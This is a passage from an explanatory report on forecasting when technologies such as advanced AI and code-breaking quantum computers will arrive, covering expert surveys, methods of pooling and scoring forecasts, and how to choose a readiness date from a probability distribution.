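Grace's team could not explain the gap but offered several possibilities. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and name one that would be among the last to become automatable, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have considered whether employers would adopt the machines, although they were instructed to consider only feasibility.

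According to Portfolio, AI Impacts collected answers for a later wave in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, after analysing 1,580 responses. The 50% date was again much earlier for all tasks (2042) than for all occupations (2098). Both dates had moved earlier within a year, but they were still 56 years apart. Because the answers predate the AI advances of 2025 and 2026, they are better evidence of how wording affects respondents than of when the technology will arrive.

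Works that cite such surveys seldom give both dates. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two. Six of the seven gave only the date for tasks.

Each of Grace's respondents saw only one question format, so nobody could ask them to resolve a contradiction between the two. An interviewer with a small panel can use both formats. If an expert is asked when the probability of arrival will reach 50% and says 20 years, but later puts the probability of arrival within 20 years at 30%, the interviewer can ask the expert to decide which answer to keep.

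### Fitting a curve to each expert's answers

A planner can turn a few answers into a full distribution by fitting a curve to them. Grace's team asked each respondent for three points and fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with two adjustable numbers. This curve can match any two points but usually misses the third. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance by year 150, the fitted probability was 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points, and the pooled result barely changed. A bad fit can matter much more for a single expert or a small panel.

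Fitting a curve can also erase the chance of "never". The invented expert's 10th percentile date is year 3 and the median is year 10.2. A lognormal curve through those two points stays close to the expert's own curve for decades, giving 76% by year 20 instead of 73%. By year 100 it has reached 99%, while the expert's curve levels off at 90%, leaving 10% for "never". Asking for the chance of "never" separately and fitting the curve to the remaining probability avoids this problem.

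### What the quantum threat survey asked and found

The best-known survey on when a CRQC might arrive is conducted every year for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies financial risk. The seventh edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (published in March 2026), surveyed 26 specialists. Their averaged answers put the probability of a CRQC at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen.

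Since 2019, the main question has been how likely it is that, within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, somebody will build a quantum computer that can factor a 2048-bit number in under a day. Such a machine could break RSA-2048 encryption.

In the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, experts choose one of seven probability ranges, from "extremely unlikely" (under 1%) to "extremely likely" (over 99%). The middle range, "about 50%", covers everything from 30% to 70%. The report gives two reasons for such coarse ranges: the experts are very uncertain, and for a serious risk the difference between 1% and 5% matters more than the difference between 30% and 35%.

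Mosca and Piani calculate the average twice, first replacing each answer with the lowest value in its bin and then with the highest. The table applies the bin values from the 2024 edition to the 2025 ten-year answers. The counts of those answers come from PostQuantum's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), a critical review of the survey.

| Chance of a CRQC within ten years | Experts | Low reading | High reading |
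|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% (two bins) | 7 | 0% or 1% | 1% or 5% |
| 5% to 30% | 6 | 5% | 30% |
| About 50% | 7 | 30% | 70% |
| Over 70% | 4 | 70% | 95% |
| Over 95% | 1 | 95% | 99% |
| Over 99% | 1 | 99% | 100% |
| **Average** | **26** | **28%** | **49%** |

The 28–49% range reflects only the width of the bins, and about half of it comes from the seven experts who chose "about 50%". It is not a margin of error or the range of expert opinion. Individual opinions are much further apart, with at least 13 of the 26 experts giving an answer entirely outside 28–49%.

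The 2024 edition, with 32 experts, gave 19–34% within ten years and 39–62% within fifteen. From 2024 to 2025, the ten-year figures therefore rose by 9 points on the low reading and 15 on the high one. Some of this rise would be expected even if the experts' views had not changed, because the ten-year period ends a year later in the 2025 edition. In the 2024 answers, each extra year between years 10 and 15 added four to six points on average, so the later end date could explain about two fifths of the rise.

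### Objections to the quantum survey

The panel has shrunk from 37 experts in 2023 to 32 in 2024 and 26 in 2025, and PostQuantum argues that two or three people changing bins could now produce a headline. The counts support this. Without the two most confident experts, the ten-year range would be 22–45%. If the 2024 and 2025 panels were independent random samples, the rise in the midpoint from about 27% to 38% would be 1.4 times its standard error, a difference chance could easily produce. Mosca and Piani try to question the same people each year, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable. They also warn against reading much into small changes, since an expert who thinks the chance is 25–35% could reasonably pick either of two bins.

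None of the 26 experts is based in China, although the panel considers it the country most likely to challenge North America's lead within five years. Secret research could also bring a CRQC sooner than published work suggests. Most of the 22 experts who answered a question about such research thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more.

The survey also missed several important results. The experts took into account a May 2025 estimate that fewer than one million physical qubits could break RSA-2048, but soon after the survey closed, another calculation put the number below 100,000 under aggressive assumptions. Mosca and Piani acknowledge that their experts may have answered with different states of the field in mind.

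The survey does not cover ECC-256, a form of encryption widely used on the internet. In the more recent *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, Shaw argues that quantum computers will threaten ECC-256 much earlier than RSA-2048. An organisation that depends on ECC-256 should therefore treat 28–49% as a probable underestimate of its own risk.

Marin Ivezic, who writes PostQuantum, would rather track measured engineering capabilities, which anyone can update when a new result appears. This would solve the problem of stale answers, but someone would still have to judge how fast the capabilities will improve. Both sides also have a commercial interest in the subject. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (Mosca and Piani, 2023) states that Mosca runs evolutionQ, which carries out the survey and sells quantum-safe security products. Ivezic founded a consulting firm that helps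 organisations prepare for quantum computers.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Suppose two experts both give lognormal distributions with a log standard deviation of 0.8. The early expert's median is 4 years and the late expert's is 25 years.

One way to combine the two experts' forecasts is to average their probabilities for each year. The early expert gives a 36% chance of arrival by year 3 and the late expert gives 0.4%, so the average is 18%. Another way is to average the logarithms of their years until arrival at each percentile. Their medians of 4 and 25 years then combine to √(4 × 25), or 10 years, and the pooled curve keeps both experts' log standard deviation of 0.8. With this method, the chance of arrival by year 3 is only 7%.

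| Years from now | Early expert | Late expert | Average of probabilities | Average of log dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 0.4% | 18% | 7% |
| 5 | 61% | 2% | 32% | 19% |
| 10 | 87% | 13% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 98% | 39% | 68% | 81% |

Both pooled curves have a median of exactly ten years, so a planner who looked only at the median would see no difference. Averaging probabilities puts the 10th and 90th percentiles at years 2.0 and 49, while averaging log dates puts them at years 3.6 and 28.

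Averaging probabilities is right when the experts have different theories and the planner can't tell which is correct. The early expert may believe that existing methods are enough, while the late expert believes that the technology needs a discovery nobody has made. If each has a 50% chance of being right, the chance of arrival by year 3 is half of 36% plus half of 0.4%, or about 18%. If one of these theories is true, a ten-year compromise between them may describe an outcome that neither expert expects.

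Averaging log dates makes sense when experts share a theory but disagree because of measurement error. For example, two experts might extrapolate the same trend from different samples of noisy data. If one overestimates the growth rate and the other underestimates it, averaging cancels some of the error.

With only two experts, however, the average itself is uncertain. Each median lies 0.92 from the midpoint in logarithms, and with two measurements the standard error of the midpoint is also 0.92. Combining this with the original log standard deviation of 0.8 gives 1.22, which raises the chance of arrival by year 3 from 7% to 16%. Justifying the lower figure takes many experts with independent errors, such as twenty, half at each median, for whom the same calculation gives 7%. Real experts read the same papers and talk to each other, so twenty of them provide less information than twenty independent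 measurements.

Averaging the dates themselves, without logarithms, gives late answers too much influence. In the two-expert example, it moves the median to 14.5 years and cuts the chance of arrival by year 3 to 2%. In Grace's 2023 survey, the team recorded "never" as 100 million years. A few such answers pushed the average 90% date for machines that can do every task to 457,000 years away, compared with a median of 50 years.

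Some statisticians prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, a rule called the geometric mean of odds. It gives extreme answers more influence than averaging the probabilities does. Adamczewski illustrates this with two experts who say 1% and 10%. Their average probability is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds corresponds to 3.2%. If the lower answer falls to 0.1%, the average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. The extra influence helps only if the expert who said 0.1% had good reason to be so confident. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the result zero, and many AI researchers gave 0% or 100%.

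With a larger panel, a planner can also take the median expert's probability for each year. Adamczewski chose this rule for the AI survey, but had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement. The median can hide a minority who expect early arrival. In the 2024 quantum survey, 18 of the 32 experts gave a CRQC less than a 1% chance within five years, so the median was below 1%, while the average of all the answers was 5–14%. A planner whose preparations take five years would probably want to know the other 14 experts' reasoning.

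A planner should fit a curve to each expert's answers before averaging the curves, because an average of dissimilar curves can give much more probability to early dates than any simple curve through its middle. A lognormal curve through the same survey's 2024 averages for years 10 and 15 gives 3–5% by year 5, well below the 5–14% average of the experts' own five-year answers.

### Does lasting disagreement call for a broad distribution?

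Toby Ord argues that disagreement among experts is a reason to hold a broad distribution. Well-informed people who draw on different fields and kinds of evidence have disagreed about AI timelines for years. A forecaster with a narrow distribution must think it very unlikely that the experts who disagree are closer to the truth. When two equally good forecasters disagree, though, each is right about half the time. Ord adds that many of these experts have broad distributions themselves. He concludes that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, and he suggests that a mixture of several experts' distributions would be a reasonable start.

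Such a mixture averages the experts' probabilities, so disagreement between them widens the combined distribution. In the two-expert example, the logarithm of the arrival date has a variance of 0.64 within each expert's distribution, and the distance between the two medians adds 0.84. The total of 1.48 is more than twice the variance of either expert's own distribution.

But disagreement doesn't always justify a broad distribution. When hundreds of people guess the weight of an ox, their guesses can vary widely while the average comes close to the truth, because their errors are independent. Ord's argument therefore also requires that experts disagree about how AI progress works, rather than just estimating the same thing with error. They do seem to disagree in this way. One major dispute is whether AI systems that do AI research will cause progress to accelerate rapidly, and averaging the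 two sides' dates doesn't resolve it.

Some of the disagreement may also come from the wording of the question. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers. About 22% thought that AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 4% thought it impossible. Researchers who can look at the same systems and disagree about whether AGI exists probably understand the term differently, even though the survey defined it. A planner should define the event before widening the distribution to cover the remaining disagreement.

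Strong new evidence also tests the argument. One of Ord's examples was Daniel Kokotajlo, known for early forecasts, whose distribution for AI that matches top human experts stretched from 2027 to beyond 2050. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo and the group's other forecasters all thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group changed its forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice its historical rate.

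Evidence like this should narrow a planner's distribution if it also persuades the experts who expected the technology to arrive late. If only the early forecasters shorten their timelines, the experts disagree more and the mixture of their forecasts becomes broader, with more probability in the next year or two. The agreement within Lifland's group is weaker evidence than it looks, because its members work together on the same model.

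Ord's conclusion is a reasonable default for AI, but it doesn't settle how much weight each expert should get. The early tail depends heavily on those weights. In the two-expert example, nearly all the probability by year 3 comes from the early expert, so giving that expert a quarter of the weight instead of half cuts the pooled probability from 18% to 9%. Equal weights suit a planner who has no evidence about which expert forecasts better, though past forecasts sometimes provide it.

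## Testing whether the probabilities can be trusted

A planner can judge forecasters by their past forecasts, but one outcome rarely proves a probability wrong. If the invented expert gives the technology a 10% chance of arriving by year 3 and it arrives in year 2, the expert may have been badly mistaken, or a one-in-ten event may have happened. The planner therefore needs to score each forecast and average the scores over many forecasts.

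### Scoring the chance of arrival by a fixed date

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The expert's 10% probability for year 3 scores 0.01 if the technology has not arrived by then and 0.81 if it has. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The same forecast scores 0.11 if the technology has not arrived and 2.3 if it has.

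Both are "proper" scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Some rules that look reasonable lack this property. Suppose the planner used the plain difference between probability and outcome, without squaring it. An expert who believes 10% and says so would expect a score of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18, but could expect a better (lower) score of 0.10 by saying 0%. The rule would reward experts for rounding small probabilities down to zero, and those are often the probabilities a planner most needs. Under the Brier score, saying 10% gives the same expert an expected score of 0.09, while saying 0% gives 0.10.

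The two proper scores, Brier and logarithmic, differ most when a forecaster gives a small probability to an event that then happens. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests) gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the month it did so. Experts in the field gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The two groups' Brier scores are almost equally bad, at 0.95 and 0.84, while their logarithmic scores differ much more clearly, at 3.8 and 2.5.

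*Countdown Regression* (2018), a paper on predicting survival times, treats this heavy penalty for confident mistakes as a drawback. It is mostly an advantage for a planner who depends on the early tail, because a 0.1% chance and a 5% chance can lead to different plans. But a single 0% forecast for something that then happens makes the average score infinite, so it is worth calculating both scores.

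### Scoring the whole curve

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, applies the Brier score to every possible deadline and adds up the results. If T is the arrival date and F the forecaster's cumulative probability, then

CRPS = ∫ (1{s ≥ T} − F(s))² ds

where the term 1{s ≥ T} is 0 before the technology arrives and 1 afterwards. The result is in years. For a forecaster who names one date with complete certainty, the CRPS is simply the number of years by which that date is wrong.

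Suppose the planner scores the invented expert over the first ten years, and the technology arrives at the end of year 6. For the years before arrival, the planner takes the area under the square of the cumulative probability, which is 0.01 at year 3 and 0.09 at year 6. This area is 0.13. For the years after arrival, it is the area under the square of the probability that the expert still gave to "not yet", which falls from 0.50 at year 6 to 0.26 at year 10. This area is 1.45, and the score is 1.59 years.

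A rival might instead use the first section's constant hazard of 6.7% a year, which gives almost the same median but makes early arrival more likely.

| What happens | Invented expert | Constant 6.7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival at year 3 | 3.40 | 2.99 |
| Arrival at year 6 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| No arrival by year 10 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

The rival does better if the technology arrives early and worse if it has still not arrived at year 10. If it arrives at year 6, the planner has no reason to prefer either of them.

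A total also doesn't show which deadlines a forecaster does well at. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated forecasts of when 10,000 products would fail. One forecaster had good information but habitually predicted that products would fail later than they did, and another had less information but used it correctly. The first gave better probabilities for deadlines up to about six and a half months, and the second for deadlines beyond seven months. A planner who needs three years to prepare should therefore look at the Brier score for year 3 as well as the total.

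### When the event has not happened yet

Most technologies that planners worry about have not arrived, so forecasts of them have no arrival date to score against. Statisticians call this right-censoring. Scoring only the forecasts for technologies that have arrived gives the wrong ranking.

Taggart and colleagues scored forecasts on only the simulated products that had failed within four months, which were 21% of the total. The forecaster with the most information and the correct distribution got an average CRPS of 0.32. Another forecaster with the same information, who systematically predicted failures too early, got a seemingly better 0.24. Every product in the sample had failed early, so predicting early failure for everything scored best. Scoring forecasts on only the AI milestones that have already been reached similarly favours anyone who expects everything soon.

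The remedy is to stop adding at the same cut-off date for every forecast, whether or not the event has happened. The ten-year scores in the table work this way. *Countdown Regression* had proposed stopping early only for the unfinished cases, but Taggart and colleagues found that this still gave the top rank to the forecaster who predicted early failures. The logarithmic score can also use a cut-off. If the event has not happened by then, the score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to that outcome, which is 0.68 for the invented expert at year 10.

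A cut-off also handles the possibility that the technology never arrives, because "never" and "after the cut-off" count as the same outcome. Forecasts that started at different times have different cut-offs, and *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) extends the method to that case. Its guarantee holds only if the end of observation gives no hidden information about the arrival date. A government that made quantum research secret just before it succeeded would violate that condition.

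Planners can score percentile dates in a similar way. For a 10th percentile date, the penalty is 0.1 for each year the technology arrives after the date and 0.9 for each year it arrives before. The expert's date is year 3, so the penalty is 1.8 if the technology arrives at year 1 and 0.7 if it has not arrived by year 10. Planners cannot properly score a mean if observations stop at a cut-off, because the mean depends on what happens afterwards. They cannot properly score a mode even when they know every arrival date, which is a good reason to ask forecasters for percentiles.

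### What old technology forecasts show

Few forecasts from past decades allow any of these calculations. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it difficult to learn much from forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and many of their forecasts were vague, like the 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Without a simple method's forecasts to compare against, nobody can tell a skilful forecast from an easy one, such as that the world's population will still exceed five billion in ten years.

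The studies that do exist report very different success rates, partly because they define success differently. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years met this standard, but only 14% of longer ones did. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reported an average accuracy of 76% for 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, based on assessments by ten senior US Army scientists and engineers.

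These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies score forecasts differently. If someone predicted a technology 20 years ahead and it arrived after 10, Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a failure, because the technology arrived outside the window of 14 to 26 years. Kott and Perconti would count it as a complete success, because the technology existed by the deadline. An organisation that had planned to be ready in year 20 would also consider the forecast a failure, because the technology would have arrived 10 years before the organisation planned to be ready.

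Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' qualifications, turning "it is possible, if research succeeds" into an unqualified prediction, so the 76% they report cannot be used to judge whether the forecasters were overconfident. They did not count technologies that appeared without anyone forecasting them, which they describe as a serious limitation. It is probably the most serious one for planners who fear being surprised.

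An older list gives better evidence of overconfidence. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, and that more than 55 had not occurred by 2000. If "very likely" meant at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener should have expected no more than about 20 failures.

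Mullins (2018), however, in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts on subjects from technology to population and found that events were as likely to come before the predicted date as after it. Fye and colleagues had found the same for technology forecasts. Mullins could verify only 57% of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess, and the unverified ones may have had a different pattern.

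The field seems to matter more. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communications came true on time, compared with less than half in other fields. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensors, computing and electronic warfare averaged 87% accuracy, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 65%. Trends in computing were already steady in 1967, which may explain part of the difference. AI forecasts may not share this advantage, since recent ones have often predicted slower progress than occurred.

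### Recent forecasts of AI and of green technology

The 2022 tournament is a better test because its 169 participants gave probabilities for precisely stated events. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI's performance on mathematics, general knowledge and reading tests, including the Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four a probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

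Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated the progress of green technology. Experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, sixty times the actual amount. Superforecasters made smaller errors in the same direction. Someone who had studied only the climate questions might have advised planners to move every arrival date later.

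Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people whose forecasts erred in both directions. The median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. It was too high for SWE-Bench Verified, which tests programming, and too low for Cybench, which tests hacking skills. The median forecast for the combined revenue of three AI companies was only about half the actual figure. Most respondents had come through an AI newsletter, and half of all respondents expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030, so the group was more bullish than most experts.

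In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored another set of AI forecasts from the previous 18 months, including some Todd had made on the Forecasting Research Institute's current expert panel. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. These forecasts were more optimistic than most panellists', but AI reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July.

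| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| SWE-Bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% (survey median) | 80.9% |
| Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (survey median) | $30.4 billion |
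| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Cost of green hydrogen, 2024 | $3.50 per kg (experts) | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes (experts) | 0.01 million tonnes |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress, experts had somewhat underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd's forecast that the leading companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. So even within AI, the direction of error depends on what people forecast.

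Three of the five interval forecasts that Todd counts contained the outcome, and the other two were much too slow. If these were 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of the five about 26% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of overconfidence.

The expert panel's other long-range forecasts will take years to resolve, but one already has, and it shows the danger of scoring a single deadline. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The forecast resolved in November 2026, when the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven famous mathematics problems on the prize list, was proved with AI's help. Its Brier score for the 2040 deadline is 0.16, which looks respectable but would have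 been the same if the solution had come in 2039. Todd had also given a probability for a nearby deadline, 7% by the end of 2027, which has a Brier score of 0.86.

Murphy and colleagues also found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts, so a typical expert's distribution is only about 70% as wide as the whole panel's. A planner who treats one expert's range as the full uncertainty will usually plan for too narrow a range.

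### Why small probabilities are hard to check

Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to each of 20 independent events. If 5% is right, there is a 74% chance that at most one of them will happen. If the true rate is 15%, that chance is still 18%. A planner who sees one event or none has some evidence for the 5%, but could easily be facing three times the stated risk.

The Brier score doesn't remove this problem. When the true rate is 15%, a forecaster who says 15% beats one who says 5% by an average of only 0.01 per question. The difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.07, so it takes about 200 independent questions for the average gap to reach two standard errors. Real contests have the same problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question.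 If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

Most AI milestones depend on the same underlying progress, so they are not independent tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI progress accelerates sharply. If it does, each of 20 milestones has a 32% chance of arriving by its deadline; otherwise, each has a 2% chance. Each milestone still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that five or more arrive is now 8%, compared with 0.3% if they were independent. A forecaster whose 5% was right could therefore appear badly wrong because of one acceleration.

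Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of tests,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of events and ρ is the average correlation between them. In this example ρ is 0.17, and the 20 milestones provide about as much information on the forecaster's calibration as five independent ones.

The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament may not have been independent. Superforecasters gave the four actual outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the questions were independent, the chance of all four outcomes would be about 3 in 100,000, which would be very strong evidence against the forecasts. If one surprise in AI progress caused all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%. That would still be a poor result, but closer to one bad mistake than to four. Todd's two misses may also have had a common cause. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often forecast a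 rate halfway between the older trend and the faster one, but the faster trend continued.

A forecast for one particular technology provides even less evidence. The invented expert gave a 90% chance that the technology would not arrive within three years. If another forecaster gave that outcome a 70% chance, three years without arrival would favour the expert's forecast by a ratio of only 1.3 to 1.

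Revisions to a forecast can give some evidence of whether its probabilities can be trusted before the technology arrives. Forecasters who know that they will probably move their dates earlier next year should do so now, so the direction of an honest forecaster's revisions should not be predictable. AI researchers' median date for machines that can do every task has moved earlier in two successive surveys, which is suggestive but far from conclusive. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel will allow more such checks. Its eighth round was the first to repeat a question from round one, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

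### Correcting the early tail

If past forecasts missed by more than their distributions implied, the planner can widen the new distribution by the same factor. Suppose the invented expert made ten earlier forecasts, and the errors, measured in logarithms, were typically 1.5 times as large as expected. Multiplying the log standard deviation of 0.9 by 1.5 gives 1.35. The chance of arrival by year 3 then rises from 10% to 19%, while the chance by year 10 only falls from 49% to 48%. The correction matters most for probabilities in the tails, which are also the hardest to check.

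Ten errors are too few to estimate that factor precisely. Its standard error is about a fifth of its value, so the corrected chance for year 3 could be anywhere from 13% to 23%. The shape of the tail is also uncertain. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the errors of technology cost forecasts followed a Student distribution, which makes extreme misses more likely than a normal distribution does.

Widening the distribution moves probability towards both early and late dates. Because most of the recent AI forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, it makes sense to move the whole curve earlier instead when a forecast is old and nobody has updated it. Doing this to a new forecast risks counting the same evidence twice, because its forecasters have also seen the faster progress. Todd had allowed for the faster trend by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts after that. For technologies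 that require large physical plants, the hydrogen and carbon-capture results would be a reason to move the curve later.

Mixing in a base rate protects against very low probabilities. Suppose an expert gives a technology a 0.5% chance of arriving within three years, and people have pursued it without success for 20 years. Laplace's rule gives 12.5%. Giving that rule a quarter of the weight raises the expert's 0.5% to 3.5%, a sevenfold increase. The same mixture raises the invented expert's 10% only to 10.6%.

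The tournament offers some support for simple baselines, because individual participants failed to beat either a rule that nothing would change or a rule that current trends would continue. But many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. A "no change" rule will always do well on such questions, but it can't predict that a technology will arrive early.

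Forecasters can practise on questions that resolve within months to learn how sure they should be when they say 10% or 90%. It is less clear whether this skill carries over to predicting when technologies will arrive decades from now. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-run risks. In Epoch AI's survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo humans by 2030 and those who expected it later scored about equally well on the events of 2025. Results on short-term questions can help identify careless forecasters, but so far they have not shown whose long-run timeline is right.

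Testing on past events gives quicker results, but the test is valid only if the forecaster doesn't know the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites leaks of information about the outcomes into such tests as one reason to doubt several claims that AI programs match superforecasters.

An interviewer can also ask the expert to imagine that the technology has arrived by year 3 and explain how it happened. The answers might include a better algorithm, a secret project or a sudden rise in funding. The expert then gives each route a probability and compares the total, allowing for overlap, with the original 10%. This can reveal a possibility the expert had overlooked, such as the continued fast trend that Todd gave too little weight.

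Good reasons do not guarantee a better forecast, however. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected high scores on SWE-Bench Verified argued that AI companies were training their models for that test and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI thinks those arguments were broadly right, but the score was lower than forecast. On Cybench, many respondents reasoned that companies would avoid reporting dangerous hacking abilities, and their forecasts were too low. An interviewer should therefore ask just as carefully how the technology could still not have arrived by year 20, and should check any large change in the early probability against a base rate.

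## Why the median is a weak planning guide

A planner who trusts a distribution still has to choose a readiness date, the date by which protection must work. If the planner chooses the median, which forecasters usually quote first, there is an even chance that the technology will arrive before that date. In the invented example, the median is year 10.2. If the technology arrives before then, it arrives 4.8 years before the median on average.

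A technology may be unlikely to arrive near its median date. The hypothetical technology has only a 16% chance of arriving between years 8 and 12, the range someone might imagine on hearing "about ten years." It has a 40% chance of arriving earlier and a 44% chance of arriving later or never.

### One forecast across several presidencies

Toby Ord makes the same point in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, using Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work. The distribution peaks in 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker realizing that such AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside even this range.

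Ord then divides the curve by US presidential term. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The next term contains the median and is the most likely of the three, but a government that planned only for that term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord objects that such a plan gives up any hedge against early arrival and any benefit from the extra time if arrival is late.

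The curve is probably out of date, because in April 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its median timelines for this kind of AI by about a year and a half. Planning is more urgent with an earlier median, but the median is still no better as a target.

Ord also warns officials against two misuses of a broad distribution. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date they prefer. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the experts agree. Ord thinks the uncertainty about AI will probably last until events are under way, when only blunt, hurried measures will be possible. Waiting is safe only if a reliable warning will come early enough to finish preparing before the technology arrives.

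### The percentile that fits the costs

The best readiness date depends on how much worse it is to be late than early. Suppose each year late costs a and each year early costs b. For a bank replacing its encryption, a might be the yearly losses from exposed accounts, and b the yearly expense of running new systems before anyone needs them. The cost of the project itself doesn't affect the choice if the bank will pay it whichever date it picks.

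Now suppose the planner moves the readiness date s slightly later, by one day. With probability F(s), the technology has already arrived by then, and the delay adds a day of being late. With probability 1 − F(s), it has not arrived, and the delay saves a day of being early. Delay is worthwhile as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected loss, so the best date is the one at which they are equal:

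a × F(s) = b × (1 − F(s))

Rearranging gives the percentile to plan on:

F(s) = b / (a + b)

The median is the right planning date only when each year of being ready too late costs as much as each year of being ready too early. If a late year costs nine times as much as an early one, the planner should use the 10th percentile date, which is year 3 in the invented example. If it costs 19 times as much, the planner should use the 5th percentile date, which is year 2.1.

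The table shows what other dates would cost if each early year costs €1 million and each late year €9 million. It counts early years only up to year 20.

| Readiness date | Chance of being late | Average years late | Average years early | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 4% | 0.02 | 9.4 | €9.6 million |
| Year 3 | 10% | 0.09 | 8.5 | €9.3 million |
| Year 4 | 17% | 0.23 | 7.6 | €9.6 million |
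| Year 6 | 29% | 0.69 | 6.1 | €12.3 million |
| Year 10.2 (median) | 50% | 2.39 | 3.6 | €25.1 million |

Planning on the median costs about 2.7 times as much as planning on year 3. But planning on year 2 or 4 costs only about 3% more than planning on year 3, so the planner doesn't need to know the cost ratio precisely. An estimate that lateness is roughly ten times worse is enough to rule out the median.

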